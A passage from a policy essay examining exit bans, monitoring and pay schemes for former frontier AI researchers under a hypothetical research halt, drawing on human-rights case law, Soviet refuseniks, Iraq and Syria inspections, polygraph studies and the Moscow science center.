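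The Briton in London cannot invoke Protocol 4 but could try Article 8 of the main convention, which protects private and family life. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey under Article 8. Turkey, like Britain, had signed the protocol without ratifying it, and its officials had for years kept the passport of a man who had settled in Germany with his family.

### When a state may refuse

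The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains how states should apply Article 12. General comments are not binding, but courts give them weight. A restriction must have a basis in law and pursue a permitted aim. It must also be proportionate, which means that it can achieve its protective purpose, is the least intrusive measure that might do so, and imposes a burden in proportion to the interest it protects.

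Suppose the American from the San Francisco lab wants to visit her sister in Lisbon. Keeping frontier methods from foreign laboratories is plausibly a national security aim. But to stop her from going, the government would have to show that a travel ban would make her less likely to pass the methods on. It would also have to explain why requiring her to report the trip would not be enough, and why the extra safety is worth what she loses.

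The committee says, as an example, that a refusal would fail this test if a state kept someone in the country "merely" because that person knows state secrets. The word "merely" leaves governments some room to refuse when they have other grounds. If officials had evidence that a researcher was going to Lisbon to meet a recruiter from a banned project, they would be relying on more than her knowledge.

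The right covers emigration as well as short trips, and includes the choice of destination. States must let people leave as a rule and restrict departure only as an exception. Their laws must set precise criteria and not give officials unlimited discretion, and officials must decide quickly and give reasons. China's approval system for AI staff has no published criteria, reasons or deadlines, so it would fail most of these requirements if the covenant bound China.

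The committee is also concerned about common obstacles, including demands for an exact itinerary, an invitation from abroad or a supporting statement from an employer, and limits on relatives travelling together. Taiwan, which is not in the UN but wrote the covenant into its law in 2009, asks its listed researchers for an itinerary and any invitation. Its rule is still much narrower than China's because it covers only trips to the mainland.

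The covenant also protects foreigners. Even a foreigner whom a state is lawfully expelling may choose where to go, provided the destination country agrees. If the Chinese visa holder lost their job and had to leave the United States, the US government would need a strong justification for blocking the trip to China. The American rule that lets officers stop non-citizens from leaving because of their technical knowledge would be hard to defend under this test unless the officers also had evidence about the person's plans.

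### Soviet refusals and the American response

The committee's example describes what the Soviet Union did for decades. Under Stalin it let almost nobody emigrate. From the late 1960s, growing numbers of Soviet Jews applied to leave for Israel, and members of other groups, such as Volga Germans and Armenians, also tried to emigrate. People whose applications failed became known as refuseniks.

Soviet officials often cited an applicant's access to state secrets as the reason for refusing permission to leave. This reason was easy to find because a great many engineers and scientists had worked at institutes with some military connection. Officials used it even against people who had left secret work years earlier, and applicants generally could not find out when the restriction would end.

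Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer, applied to emigrate in 1970. The authorities refused, citing his past secret work, and did not let him leave until 1987. Alexander Lerner, a prominent specialist in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, waited for permission from 1971 to 1988. Knowledge of 1960s electronics can hardly have been worth protecting by the late 1980s.

Applying to leave the Soviet Union was risky. Many applicants lost their jobs, and the state could then prosecute them for "parasitism", the offence of not working. In June 1970, 16 people tried to hijack a small plane to escape. Their trial drew attention abroad, and the Soviet Union temporarily let more people leave.

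In August 1972 the Soviet government began to charge educated emigrants for their degrees. A graduate of Moscow State University had to pay 12,200 roubles, about seven years' average salary. Officially, the fee repaid the state for their education, but it also discouraged skilled people from leaving. Twenty-one American Nobel laureates condemned it, and the government stopped collecting it in 1973.

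Congress responded with the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, which President Gerald Ford signed in January 1975. It denied normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that refused their citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal amount to leave. The president could waive it if doing so would promote freer emigration. The United States stopped applying the amendment to Russia in December 2012.

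The amendment's effect is disputed. The Soviet Union rejected the planned trade agreement, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. It then rose to about 51,000 in 1979 and dropped below 1,000 in 1984. Emigration tracked US-Soviet relations more closely than it tracked the amendment. But the law committed the United States to the position that a state may not stop its people from leaving in order to retain their skills, and an American exit ban on AI researchers would be awkward to reconcile with that.

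In May 1991 a Soviet law let people who were refused permission to leave on secrecy grounds appeal to a special commission and then to a court. A 1996 Russian law limited secrecy bans to five years after a person last saw top-secret material, although a government commission could extend them to ten. These limits were a large improvement on Slepak's 17-year wait, but the European court still found the bans unlawful.

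### Why the Strasbourg court rejected Russia's bans

Arkadiy Bartik began working for Raduga, a state agency that developed rockets, in 1977 and resigned in August 1996. Early the next year his father, who lived in Germany, fell ill, and Bartik applied for a passport to visit him. Officials refused to give him one until 2001. The Russian courts checked that the documents he had used were still secret and upheld the refusal, although he had returned them all before he applied.

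The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Bartik in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). It accepted that national security could be a legitimate aim but found no link between the ban and that aim. In Soviet times, a travel ban had worked together with censorship of letters and a prohibition on unsupervised contact with foreigners. By 1997 Bartik could write to foreigners freely or meet them in Moscow, so the ban no longer prevented him from passing on secrets. The court also noted that he had been unable to go abroad for a total of 24 years. It awarded him €3,000 for distress. He was living in the United States by then.

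Russia argued that its next case was different. Sergey Soltysyak, a military officer with access to secret data on rocket tests at the Baikonur launch site, had signed a contract accepting a possible travel ban of five years and received 20 percent more pay for his secret work. He left the army in 2004, and the authorities refused him a passport until August 2009, eight months longer than the law and his contract allowed. He had relatives in Ukraine and Latvia.

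In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that the applicant could pass on the secrets he knew without going abroad or even meeting anyone. It dismissed as "mere conjecture" the claim that foreign agents or terrorists might abduct him, since officials had never assessed the danger to him personally. Russia was by then the only Council of Europe member state with such a ban on private travel, so the court required a "particularly compelling justification", which Russia did not provide.

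*Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018) joined the cases of ten people whose travel bans ended roughly three to five years after they left their jobs. Gennady Berkovich had worked at an institute that developed air-defence weapons. The institute sent him to France, China and Greece while he worked there, but it kept his passport after he resigned, and he could not get a new one until 2009.

Another applicant, Igor Boldyrev, visited his elderly parents in Estonia more than ten times while in the army. After he retired, the authorities would not let him visit them. A Moscow court called his parents' poor health "of no legal significance", and he missed his mother's funeral in 2009.

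The judges found it paradoxical that these people had travelled most freely while they still had access to fresh secrets. They also rejected the argument that the applicants had given up their right by signing their contracts. The terms were standard and non-negotiable, and the extra pay was for handling secrets and stopped when the job ended. The court held that even real consent would not have justified the ban, because the ban still did not serve its purpose.

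Russia did not change its practice much. Its justice ministry claimed that people could now appeal to the foreign ministry and often won, but Meduza's *Russia says it's fulfilling its obligations as a member of the Council* (2019) found that passports were almost never issued in these cases. In *Baranov v. Russia* (2020), the court took up a follow-up complaint from a former security-service officer.

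The rulings count heavily against a travel ban that would stop an AI researcher from visiting a sick parent. They give less guidance about a researcher who plans to emigrate and work for a banned project, because none of the applicants had a job with a foreign weapons program. The court mentioned that Armenia and Ukraine limited permanent emigration by people who knew secrets while still letting them take private trips, but it did not decide whether that was lawful.

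### Testing the case for AI exit controls

An advocate of exit controls would have to explain why AI researchers differ from rocket engineers. The best argument has four premises:

1. Frontier development outside the agreement could cause a catastrophe.
2. A few experienced researchers could decide whether such a project succeeds.
3. Those researchers are more dangerous abroad than at home.
4. No milder measure would reduce the danger enough.

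If all four are true, it seems reasonable for a government to stop these researchers from leaving, at least for a while.

Governments that had agreed to halt frontier development would presumably accept that the harm could be catastrophic, and a court would probably defer to that judgment. But nuclear weapons could also cause catastrophic harm, and the court found that the founding members of the Council of Europe had never restricted their citizens' private travel. Those members include Britain and France, which both employed bomb designers. A severe danger can justify a heavier burden on the individual only if the measure does something to reduce that danger.

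A few researchers would probably be critical to a program if they joined one that has chips but lacks frontier experience. Most of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies are probably not critical, and most would never join a banned project.

Suppose 50 of the 5,000 would join one if they could travel. A ban on everyone would restrict 99 harmless people for each recruit it stopped. If investigators could instead identify 80 percent of the recruits and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the others, the government could restrict just those 40 recruits and about 250 harmless people, or roughly six harmless people for each recruit. It would also miss ten recruits, possibly enough to matter. The percentages are invented, but a court would want to know why the government had not tried to distinguish likely recruits from everyone else.

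Whether researchers are more dangerous abroad depends on what they would pass on. They can send a short finding in a message without leaving the country, just as Bartik could have sent his secrets in a letter. But moving abroad would make it safer to give months of guidance, because an adviser in San Francisco would risk arrest throughout, while one in a non-member state would not.

An exit ban could therefore keep researchers where the police can enforce a law against helping foreign labs, a purpose that Russia did not put forward. Courts already let states take the passports of some people who face criminal charges, but most researchers would not be suspects. The argument also works only if the state has first made such help a crime.

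The claim that nothing milder would work is the hardest to establish. A government could require notice of travel, pay researchers to take other work, restrict the foreign lab's supply of chips, or prosecute those who help it. None of these is certain to stop a determined researcher, and a prosecutor can do little once the researcher is in a state that will not extradite. The claim is therefore most plausible for someone who has already agreed to join a banned project in such a state. For anyone else, the government would be assuming that milder measures fail without having tried them.

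A government facing a sudden crisis might not have time to try them. The covenant lets a state suspend the right to leave in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, if the state officially declares the emergency and does no more than the situation strictly requires. A suspension could cover a few weeks while officials set up a register and made job offers, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement meant to last for decades.

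### A short ban on travel to named countries

Suppose a law let a judge bar a particular researcher from traveling to a short list of countries for six months. Officials would need evidence that the researcher planned to help a banned project there. The researcher would receive full pay and would get a hearing within two weeks. Officials would need fresh evidence to renew the travel ban.

This would stand a much better chance in court than an open-ended ban on all foreign travel. The American could still visit her sister in Lisbon, and a judge would examine her plans as well as her knowledge, which the Russian courts failed to do. There are partial precedents for a list of countries. Russia told the Strasbourg court that the Netherlands forbade its soldiers and intelligence staff to visit certain states, including Iran. The judges replied that limits on travel to war zones might be a reasonable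 precaution and were "in no way comparable" to a ban on leaving Russia at all. But a peaceful country with a frontier lab is not a war zone, so a government would still have to justify listing it.

Paying researchers would address the complaint that Russia gave people nothing for the years when they could not travel. It would lighten the burden, but it could not justify a ban that failed to protect anything.

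A narrow ban would also be easier to evade. A researcher barred from travelling to one country could fly to Lisbon and buy a ticket to that country there. Portugal could check for such bans, but it would then be restricting her right to leave Portugal and would need its own legal basis. Other member states would need similar laws for the list to work.

A six-month ban would do little to make a researcher's know-how obsolete. On the earlier assumptions of a one-year lead and threefold yearly gains, the researcher's methods could cut the computing needs of a nearly stagnant program by a factor of 3 on the first day of the ban and by about 2.9 on the last. Removing most of that advantage would take a ban of about a decade, which a court would be very unlikely to accept. Repeatedly renewing a shorter ban would lead to the same problem, because the Strasbourg court requires a state to justify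 a restriction for as long as it lasts.

A short ban is therefore most useful for gaining time. It could keep a researcher in the country while investigators examined a suspicious job offer or the joint project decided on an application. An open-ended ban might keep more know-how in the country, but it would almost certainly violate Protocol 4 in the states that have ratified it, and in the United States or Britain it would be very hard to reconcile with the covenant.

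### Brain drain and dangerous knowledge

Philosophers have debated whether a state may keep skilled citizens from leaving, but their concern is brain drain rather than dangerous knowledge. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), Gillian Brock and Michael Blake consider doctors, nurses and other professionals who leave poor countries that badly need them. Brock argues that a poor but legitimate government may require these professionals, in return for their training, to work for a short period before they leave or to pay tax for a time afterwards, as long as they knew the terms before training began.

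Blake thinks that skilled people might have moral duties to their compatriots, but that a liberal state may not enforce those duties by keeping them in the country. A state has authority over people because they live under its laws, and Blake denies that this authority allows it to stop them from leaving to live under another state's laws.

Brock's argument would give only limited support to AI exit controls, because the United States and Britain are rich, and many of their frontier researchers trained in other countries or gained their most valuable knowledge at a private company's expense. Her requirement of advance notice also counts against a ban imposed on researchers after their firms had to stop. The Soviet degree fee shows how a government can misuse the idea of repayment, although Brock's argument would not have applied to the Soviet Union, which was neither poor in the relevant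 sense nor legitimate by her standards.

Blake's objection does not settle the matter either. A doctor who emigrates takes away a benefit, but a researcher who joins a banned project may endanger people everywhere. A state that stops the researcher is trying to prevent that danger, not claiming a right to use the researcher's talents. Its action is closer to quarantine, which liberal states accept for short periods.

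But someone with an infectious disease can harm others without meaning to, while a researcher has to decide to help a banned project. A government should therefore have evidence of that decision, or at least of serious preparations, before it stops a researcher at the airport.

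## Monitoring former frontier researchers at home

Exit controls and export rules do not apply to a researcher who joins a covert project at home and shares nothing with a foreigner. The American in San Francisco could keep her job at her old lab and spend her evenings on banned research for a company across the bay. A do-not-assist statute could make that work a crime, but the police could enforce it only if they found out about the work.

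Monitors could look for the chips, but early experiments may need only eight or so, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Until a project acquired many more chips, the best evidence that it existed might come from people who knew about it.

Scher's June 2026 survey lists 28 ways to verify a research ban. Eight concern covert projects and are roughly ranked by weighing their usefulness against drawbacks such as lost privacy. Whistleblowers rank first, followed by intelligence gathering and interviews, while polygraphs and sting operations rank last. Other measures, such as auditors and monitoring software, are for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, as excluded firms would have to do.

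Monitoring also has to convince researchers that the ban will be enforced. Scher guesses that criminalization would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. This guess is based on the general observation that most people and companies obey the law, partly because they fear punishment, and that investors avoid illegal businesses. It doesn't draw on data from past research bans. If researchers thought nobody was monitoring them, many more might continue their work.

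### Job records, auditors and work computers

The lightest measure is to track where former frontier researchers work, as the MIRI draft agreement proposes. Tax offices already have records of who pays most employees, though American law tightly restricts what they may share. Job records might show that six specialists in large training runs had left different firms in the same month and joined the same unknown company.

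Outsiders have detected secret research from changes in scientists' behavior before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Under a ban, everyone would stop publishing frontier research, so a researcher's silence would not be a sign of secret work, and investigators would have to rely more on which jobs former researchers take.

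Job records would also raise false alarms, because some people leave their jobs to look after a baby or live off their shares. An American working on a project in the evenings would look like any other employee in those records.

Auditors would see more of what people do at work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher and colleagues propose something similar for former AI research organisations. They would also add monitoring software on work devices, overseen by the inspectors, and secure workplaces that bar personal devices where monitoring alone might not be enough. Many companies already run such software to protect their data, but letting outside inspectors oversee it would be new.

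For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated code review, which could flag suspected violations so that humans read only the flagged code. This would be much less intrusive for employees than having an inspector read their files, provided the reviewing AI made few mistakes. But neither method would detect work at undeclared workplaces.

### What weapons scientists told inspectors

Inspectors could also interview researchers, wherever they work. UN inspectors tried this in Iraq in the months before the 2003 invasion. Saddam Hussein's government said it had destroyed its banned weapons but lacked the documents to prove it, so the inspectors wanted to hear from the scientists who had taken part. By late January they had requested private interviews with 13 Iraqis and held none, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. The two Iraqis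 invited most recently had both insisted on having a witness.

Iraq agreed in February, under UN pressure, to let scientists talk to inspectors in private. Reuters reported soon afterwards that the inspectors had held three interviews without a tape recorder. By the time they left on 18 March, they had held 14 of the 54 interviews they had requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). They never got to question the scientists who had helped destroy Iraq's anthrax.

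Chief inspector Hans Blix said that month that it was hard to rule out undue influence on anyone interviewed inside Iraq, and that he would ask for interviews abroad, according to PBS's *Findings of the U.N. Weapons Inspectors in Iraq*. Some American officials had wanted to take unwilling scientists out of the country by force. Blix replied, "We are not going to abduct anybody," according to Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists*.

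Blix (2003) said in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that the regime had "cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews". His inspectors had found no evidence of a revived weapons program, and the American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles, so many of the scientists who would not talk alone probably had no weapons to hide. They had reason to fear their own government whatever they said, which made their refusal poor evidence of guilt.

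Iraq also had to prove a negative. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by Blix's commission of its own work, calls this a "mission impossible" in many cases. An innocent researcher would have the same difficulty. Even if the American showed inspectors everything she had done at work, she could not prove that she had done no frontier research at home in the evenings.

The review is more encouraging about deterrence. Iraq halted some hidden missile projects in the early 1990s once regular monitoring was fully running, and resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Senior Iraqis later said in interviews that inspections had deterred them. UNMOVIC was judging its own record, and its inspectors were backed by sanctions and the threat of force, but the timing of Iraq's missile work supports the claim.

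The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview anyone who works at a facility they are inspecting, but only with representatives of the inspected state in the room. The state can object to a question as irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the inspectors submit the question in writing, and the state answers it instead of the employee. The inspectors can record a refusal in their report. Such interviews may clarify how a plant keeps its records, but few employees would expose a secret program in front of the government that runs it.

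Syria joined the convention in 2013 and concealed part of its chemical weapons program for more than a decade. The Assad government fell in December 2024. In January 2026, inspectors used information from interviews with the program's former experts to locate a military base near Aleppo, where they went to assess undeclared containers for chemical ingredients and 75 undeclared cylinders, according to the OPCW (2026), which oversees the convention. The Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* reports that inspectors have also collected more than 6,000 documents and have information on over 100 further sites that may have been involved. The experts presumably knew much of this before the government fell, but speaking was far safer once it could no longer punish them.

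Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would conduct the interviews, and a researcher's home state could oversee them to prevent misconduct. That would protect the Hangzhou researcher from a bullying American interviewer. But if the Chinese government were running the covert project, the researcher would have to reveal it in front of Chinese officials. A lawyer of the researcher's choice could guard against misconduct with less risk. Interviews abroad would be safer still, but only if the researcher's family could leave too. China already requires some relatives of AI staff to get permission to travel.

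In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would limit interviews. If banned research is a crime, an American researcher can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate her, and the government can compel her to answer only by promising not to use her answers against her. That promise might be worthwhile for the government if she were a junior member of a team and could identify its leaders. A researcher on a visa has the same right to silence but might be afraid to use it.

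### Testing 5,000 researchers with a polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. But a truthful person may react the same way for fear of not being believed. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, and concluded that the test does much better than chance but makes many mistakes. The test is probably less accurate for screening, where the questions are vaguer. A researcher asked about "restricted work" might be nervous just because they are unsure what counts.

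The council calculated what would happen if a government tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than it thought realistic. If examiners set the test to catch about 80 percent of spies, 8 of the 10 fail. So do 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 16 percent. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is

8 / (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. Examiners can reduce the false alarms by requiring stronger reactions before they fail anyone. Only 39 innocent people then fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

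The table applies the same error rates to the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. It shows the results if 5 of them have joined covert projects, the same proportion as the council's spies, and if 50 have.

| Violators among 5,000 | Setting | Violators who fail | Innocent people who fail | Violators who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sensitive | 4 | About 800 | 1 |
| 5 | Strict | 1 | About 20 | 4 |
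| 50 | Sensitive | 40 | About 790 | 10 |
| 50 | Strict | 10 | About 19 | 40 |

A polygraph is more useful when more of the people tested are guilty. With 50 violators, the sensitive setting flags about 20 innocent researchers for each violator it catches, compared with 200 if there are five. But a government would not know beforehand how many violators there were, and there would be few if the ban worked well.

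Testing people every year would add to the false alarms. If errors were independent from year to year, 58 percent of innocent researchers would fail the sensitive test at least once in five years. In practice the same nervous people would probably fail repeatedly, so the harm would fall on fewer people. The council also cites evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe them guilty. Both conditions could apply to the Chinese visa holder.

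The council advised agencies that screen with polygraphs to treat a failure as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for dismissal. Scher similarly suggests that even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. But doctors can usually follow a rough screening test with a better one, and no such test exists for lying. An agency would have to investigate about 800 innocent researchers by slower means to find four violators.

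Polygraphs may still deter people or prompt confessions, because many people believe they work. The council thought this likely, but warned that officials who also believe this may relax other precautions. The US Energy Department later cut its screening program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

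American companies once used polygraph tests widely. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that about 400,000 workers a year were harmed by wrongly failing them. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using polygraphs but exempted government agencies. A government that wanted to test former frontier researchers in private jobs would probably need a new law.

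### Reports from inside a project

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which lets people report financial wrongdoing anonymously, protects them from retaliation and pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

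The chance that somebody talks rises quickly with the size of a project. If each of *n* members independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^n

If each member of a team doing banned research had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 64 percent for a team of 50 but only 18 percent for a team of ten. The 2 percent is invented, and members of a close-knit team might be less likely to report one another. But the comparison suggests that whistleblowing will become less effective if AI agents let ten people do the work of 50.

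Whistleblower rewards funded by penalties are poorly suited to exposing a covert government project. The government would not pay a penalty, so the other member states would have to fund the reward. The government would also regard the whistleblower as a traitor. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, described the country's secret weapons program to a London newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would probably matter more to someone in that position than a reward.

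### Watching people who have done nothing wrong

Scher argues that whistleblower channels are "minimally invasive" and hard for bad actors to repurpose. The first claim is largely right, since nobody investigates a researcher until someone reports a suspicion. But a report may lead to a search, and the person reporting may be mistaken or want the reward. Because the technical body could change which research is banned, even careful colleagues would sometimes report lawful work.

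The second claim is weaker because officials in a country without independent courts could use a hotline for reporting scientists to punish whomever they liked. The hotline intrudes little only if a judge examines the evidence before anyone searches a home, and if people who knowingly make false reports face a penalty.

The other measures affect people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. A 28-year-old who spent one year at a frontier lab could face job checks and interviews for decades. Employees with security clearances have to report foreign travel only while they hold a sensitive post, but a former frontier researcher's duties would have no obvious end. Know-how would become outdated slowly during a halt, so a government would have a reason to keep monitoring them for a decade or more.

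Scher warns that governments could misuse monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Monitoring could have these effects even if no one intended them. A researcher who publicly argues that the agreement is a mistake has a possible motive for breaking it, so an investigator might watch them more closely, and other critics would learn to keep quiet.

Foreign inspectors might also be spies. UNMOVIC acknowledged in its review that its predecessor in Iraq, UNSCOM, depended on staff and equipment from a few governments and that many saw it as under American influence. Iraq accused UNSCOM of gathering intelligence. American and Chinese auditors inside each other's AI companies would face the same suspicion.

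A reporting channel can also expose abuses by the monitors. Scher cites a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. The resulting reports described CIA surveillance of American journalists and anti-war activists. An AI agreement's channel could do the same if it accepted complaints about inspectors and sent them to someone outside the inspectors' agency.

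American law treats some kinds of monitoring as more intrusive than others. Police generally need a warrant to search a home or read private messages, and since *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) they have generally needed one to get someone's location records from a phone company. In Britain, the government would have to show that even a register of researchers' jobs was a proportionate interference with private life.

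A register would be easier to defend if it recorded only employers and job titles and dropped people after a fixed number of years. Inspectors could then ask for an interview when the register or a colleague's report gave them a specific reason, and go to a judge for anything more. They would miss some covert work, including the American's evening project if nobody there reported it.

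## Paying researchers to stay

A government could offer former researchers enough money and interesting work that few would want to leave, instead of stopping them at the border or monitoring them at home. This option matters legally even if no government tries it, because courts applying the proportionality test consider whether a milder measure would achieve the same aim. A job offer is milder than either restriction because it takes nothing away from the researcher. If a good salary would keep the American in San Francisco in permitted work, the government would struggle to justify taking her passport.

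This argument is strongest against measures that burden people who have done nothing wrong, such as exit bans. It is weaker against a do-not-assist law, since a state can forbid dangerous help and also pay people to make them less tempted to give it. A court would still want to know whether payment works, and most of the evidence on that concerns Soviet weapons scientists.

### The science center in Moscow

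After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their pay. Western governments feared that they would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which would pay these scientists to do civilian research.

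The first American contribution was $25 million (Alessi and Lehman 1998, *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*). But Russia's parliament, which was fighting with President Boris Yeltsin, refused to consider the agreement, and the center did not approve its first projects until March 1994. By then, the scientists had waited more than two years. Frontier AI researchers would have foreign offers within days of a ban, so a government would need the money and jobs ready beforehand.

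Teams of scientists proposed projects, which their own government and the donors had to approve. The center then paid the scientists tax-free, directly into their personal bank accounts. Senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day when the average Russian wage was about $4, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors. The projects included work on cancer drugs, reactor safety and environmental cleanup. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) describes an aviation institute that studied the turbulence behind aircraft so that planes could safely take off and land closer together.

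By December 2017 the center had given $569.4 million in research grants to more than 76,000 scientists, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*. That averages about $7,500 per scientist over 24 years. Total project funding, which includes equipment and other costs, was more than $1.2 billion.

### What Russian scientists told a survey

Nobody knows how many Soviet weapons scientists went to hostile states, but some were willing to sell their skills. In March 1992 Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute who was desperate for work, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Recruiters kept trying after the center opened. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reports that in 1998 American journalists found Iranian business cards at several former biological weapons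 institutes near Moscow, and that two people there said they knew about half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran.

The best evidence on whether grants helped comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. They asked whether the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field.

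About 21 percent said they would, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball. The figure was 12 percent among people who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among those who had not. (These two figures imply an overall share of 18 or 19 percent, so at least one of the three is imprecise.) Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian ones. Weapons researchers were as willing as anyone else.

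If the grants caused the whole difference, every 100 grants changed the minds of 13 people. At $7,500 per grant, that is about $58,000 for each mind changed, which is cheap. But the center and other donors chose whom to fund, and scientists with Western contacts and good prospects at home may have been more likely to win grants and less interested in North Korea anyway. The survey also measured only what people said they would consider, and probably few of them ever had an offer.

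The survey also missed many of the bomb designers who worried Western governments most, because the nuclear ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. The State Department program that funded the center paid for the survey too, which is another reason for caution. Still, a gap of 13 points is large, and the money probably had some effect.

Most respondents favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. AI researchers might likewise accept some restrictions if they came with decent work.

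### What the auditors found

The center's grants were mostly part-time. GAO found that in 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent 100 days or fewer on them. The project agreements did not forbid these scientists from doing weapons research for their Russian institutes during the rest of the year, and the auditors had no right to ask what they were doing. According to the National Research Council, when newspapers raised a similar worry in 1995, the center's officials said that its aim had always been to reduce the risk of proliferation by offering scientists other work, not to stop all weapons research in the former Soviet Union. That compromise would not work for an AI program, because a researcher with a half-time grant could spend the rest of their time on a covert project.

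The State Department also could not verify that the people it paid had been weapons scientists, and relied on their governments to certify that they had. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the program did not reach their staff. A member state with a covert AI project could similarly keep its best researchers out of a payment scheme.

Auditors were harsher about a separate program at the US Energy Department. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists paid through the 97 projects it examined claimed no weapons experience. About 970 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists who might otherwise have gone to the West. The department had no plan for ending the program,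 although a senior Russian nuclear official said it was no longer relevant.

### After Russia left

Russia announced in August 2010 that it would leave the ISTC. By then the country had oil money and found foreign aid embarrassing, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011), and its security service had long worried that scientists would let secrets slip to foreign colleagues. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, thought the center's support for weapons institutes had probably undone any good it did. Matthew Bunn of Harvard called the center a "lifeline" for people who might have become desperate in the 1990s. Both could be right, since the grants may have met scientists' basic needs in 1995 but only subsidised laboratories by 2008.

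The center moved to Kazakhstan in 2015, and its work is now quite different. According to ISTC, its board approved three Japanese-funded projects in December 2025, including one on how wild cereals respond to radioactive contamination. The following month, President Trump ordered the United States to leave a sister center in Kyiv, which had put more than $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*.

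AI researchers would have reason to worry about similar withdrawals. A government about to leave an AI agreement could stop paying its researchers just when foreign labs most wanted them. Member states could reduce that risk by putting several years' pay into an independent fund at the start.

### Hiring scientists before a rival does

The United States has also kept scientists from a rival by hiring them. Under Operation Paperclip, it brought about 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to America after the Second World War, partly to deny them to the Soviet Union. The best known was Wernher von Braun, who came with much of his rocket team. In October 1946, the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 German specialists, mostly by force.

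Paperclip could offer von Braun's team more of the work they already did, which the Moscow center could not offer its scientists. But American officials were so eager to recruit the Germans that they played down Nazi records, including von Braun's. He had been an SS officer, and concentration camp prisoners had built his rockets. A joint AI project that hired researchers mainly to keep them from rivals would face similar pressure to overlook what its security checks turned up.

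### What 5,000 researchers would cost

AI researchers cost far more than Soviet physicists did. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000 (Fortune, 2026). That average includes non-research staff and excludes salaries. It also excludes one-off bonuses for research and engineering staff, some of which reached several million dollars, according to Calcalist. Companies were also spending hundreds of millions of dollars to poach top experts, according to Wilkins's *Well Stocked*.

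The table shows the cost of paying the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies for two years. The lowest rate is a third of OpenAI's average stock pay. The last row adds a much larger sum for 150 people, which is how many David Luan would trust to develop a frontier model.

| Pay | Cost over two years |
|---|---|
| $500,000 a year each | $5 billion |
| $1.5 million a year each | $15 billion |
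| $1.5 million a year each, but $50 million a year for 150 people | About $30 billion |

These sums are large for a government program but small for the AI industry. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had committed roughly $800 billion to computing and had $131 billion on hand. The middle option would cost less than 2 percent of Anthropic's computing commitments.

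A government might not need to match what researchers earned before the ban. Much of that pay was in shares, which a ban would probably make less valuable, and the firms would stop bidding against each other for frontier staff. The government would then be competing mainly with offers from non-member states.

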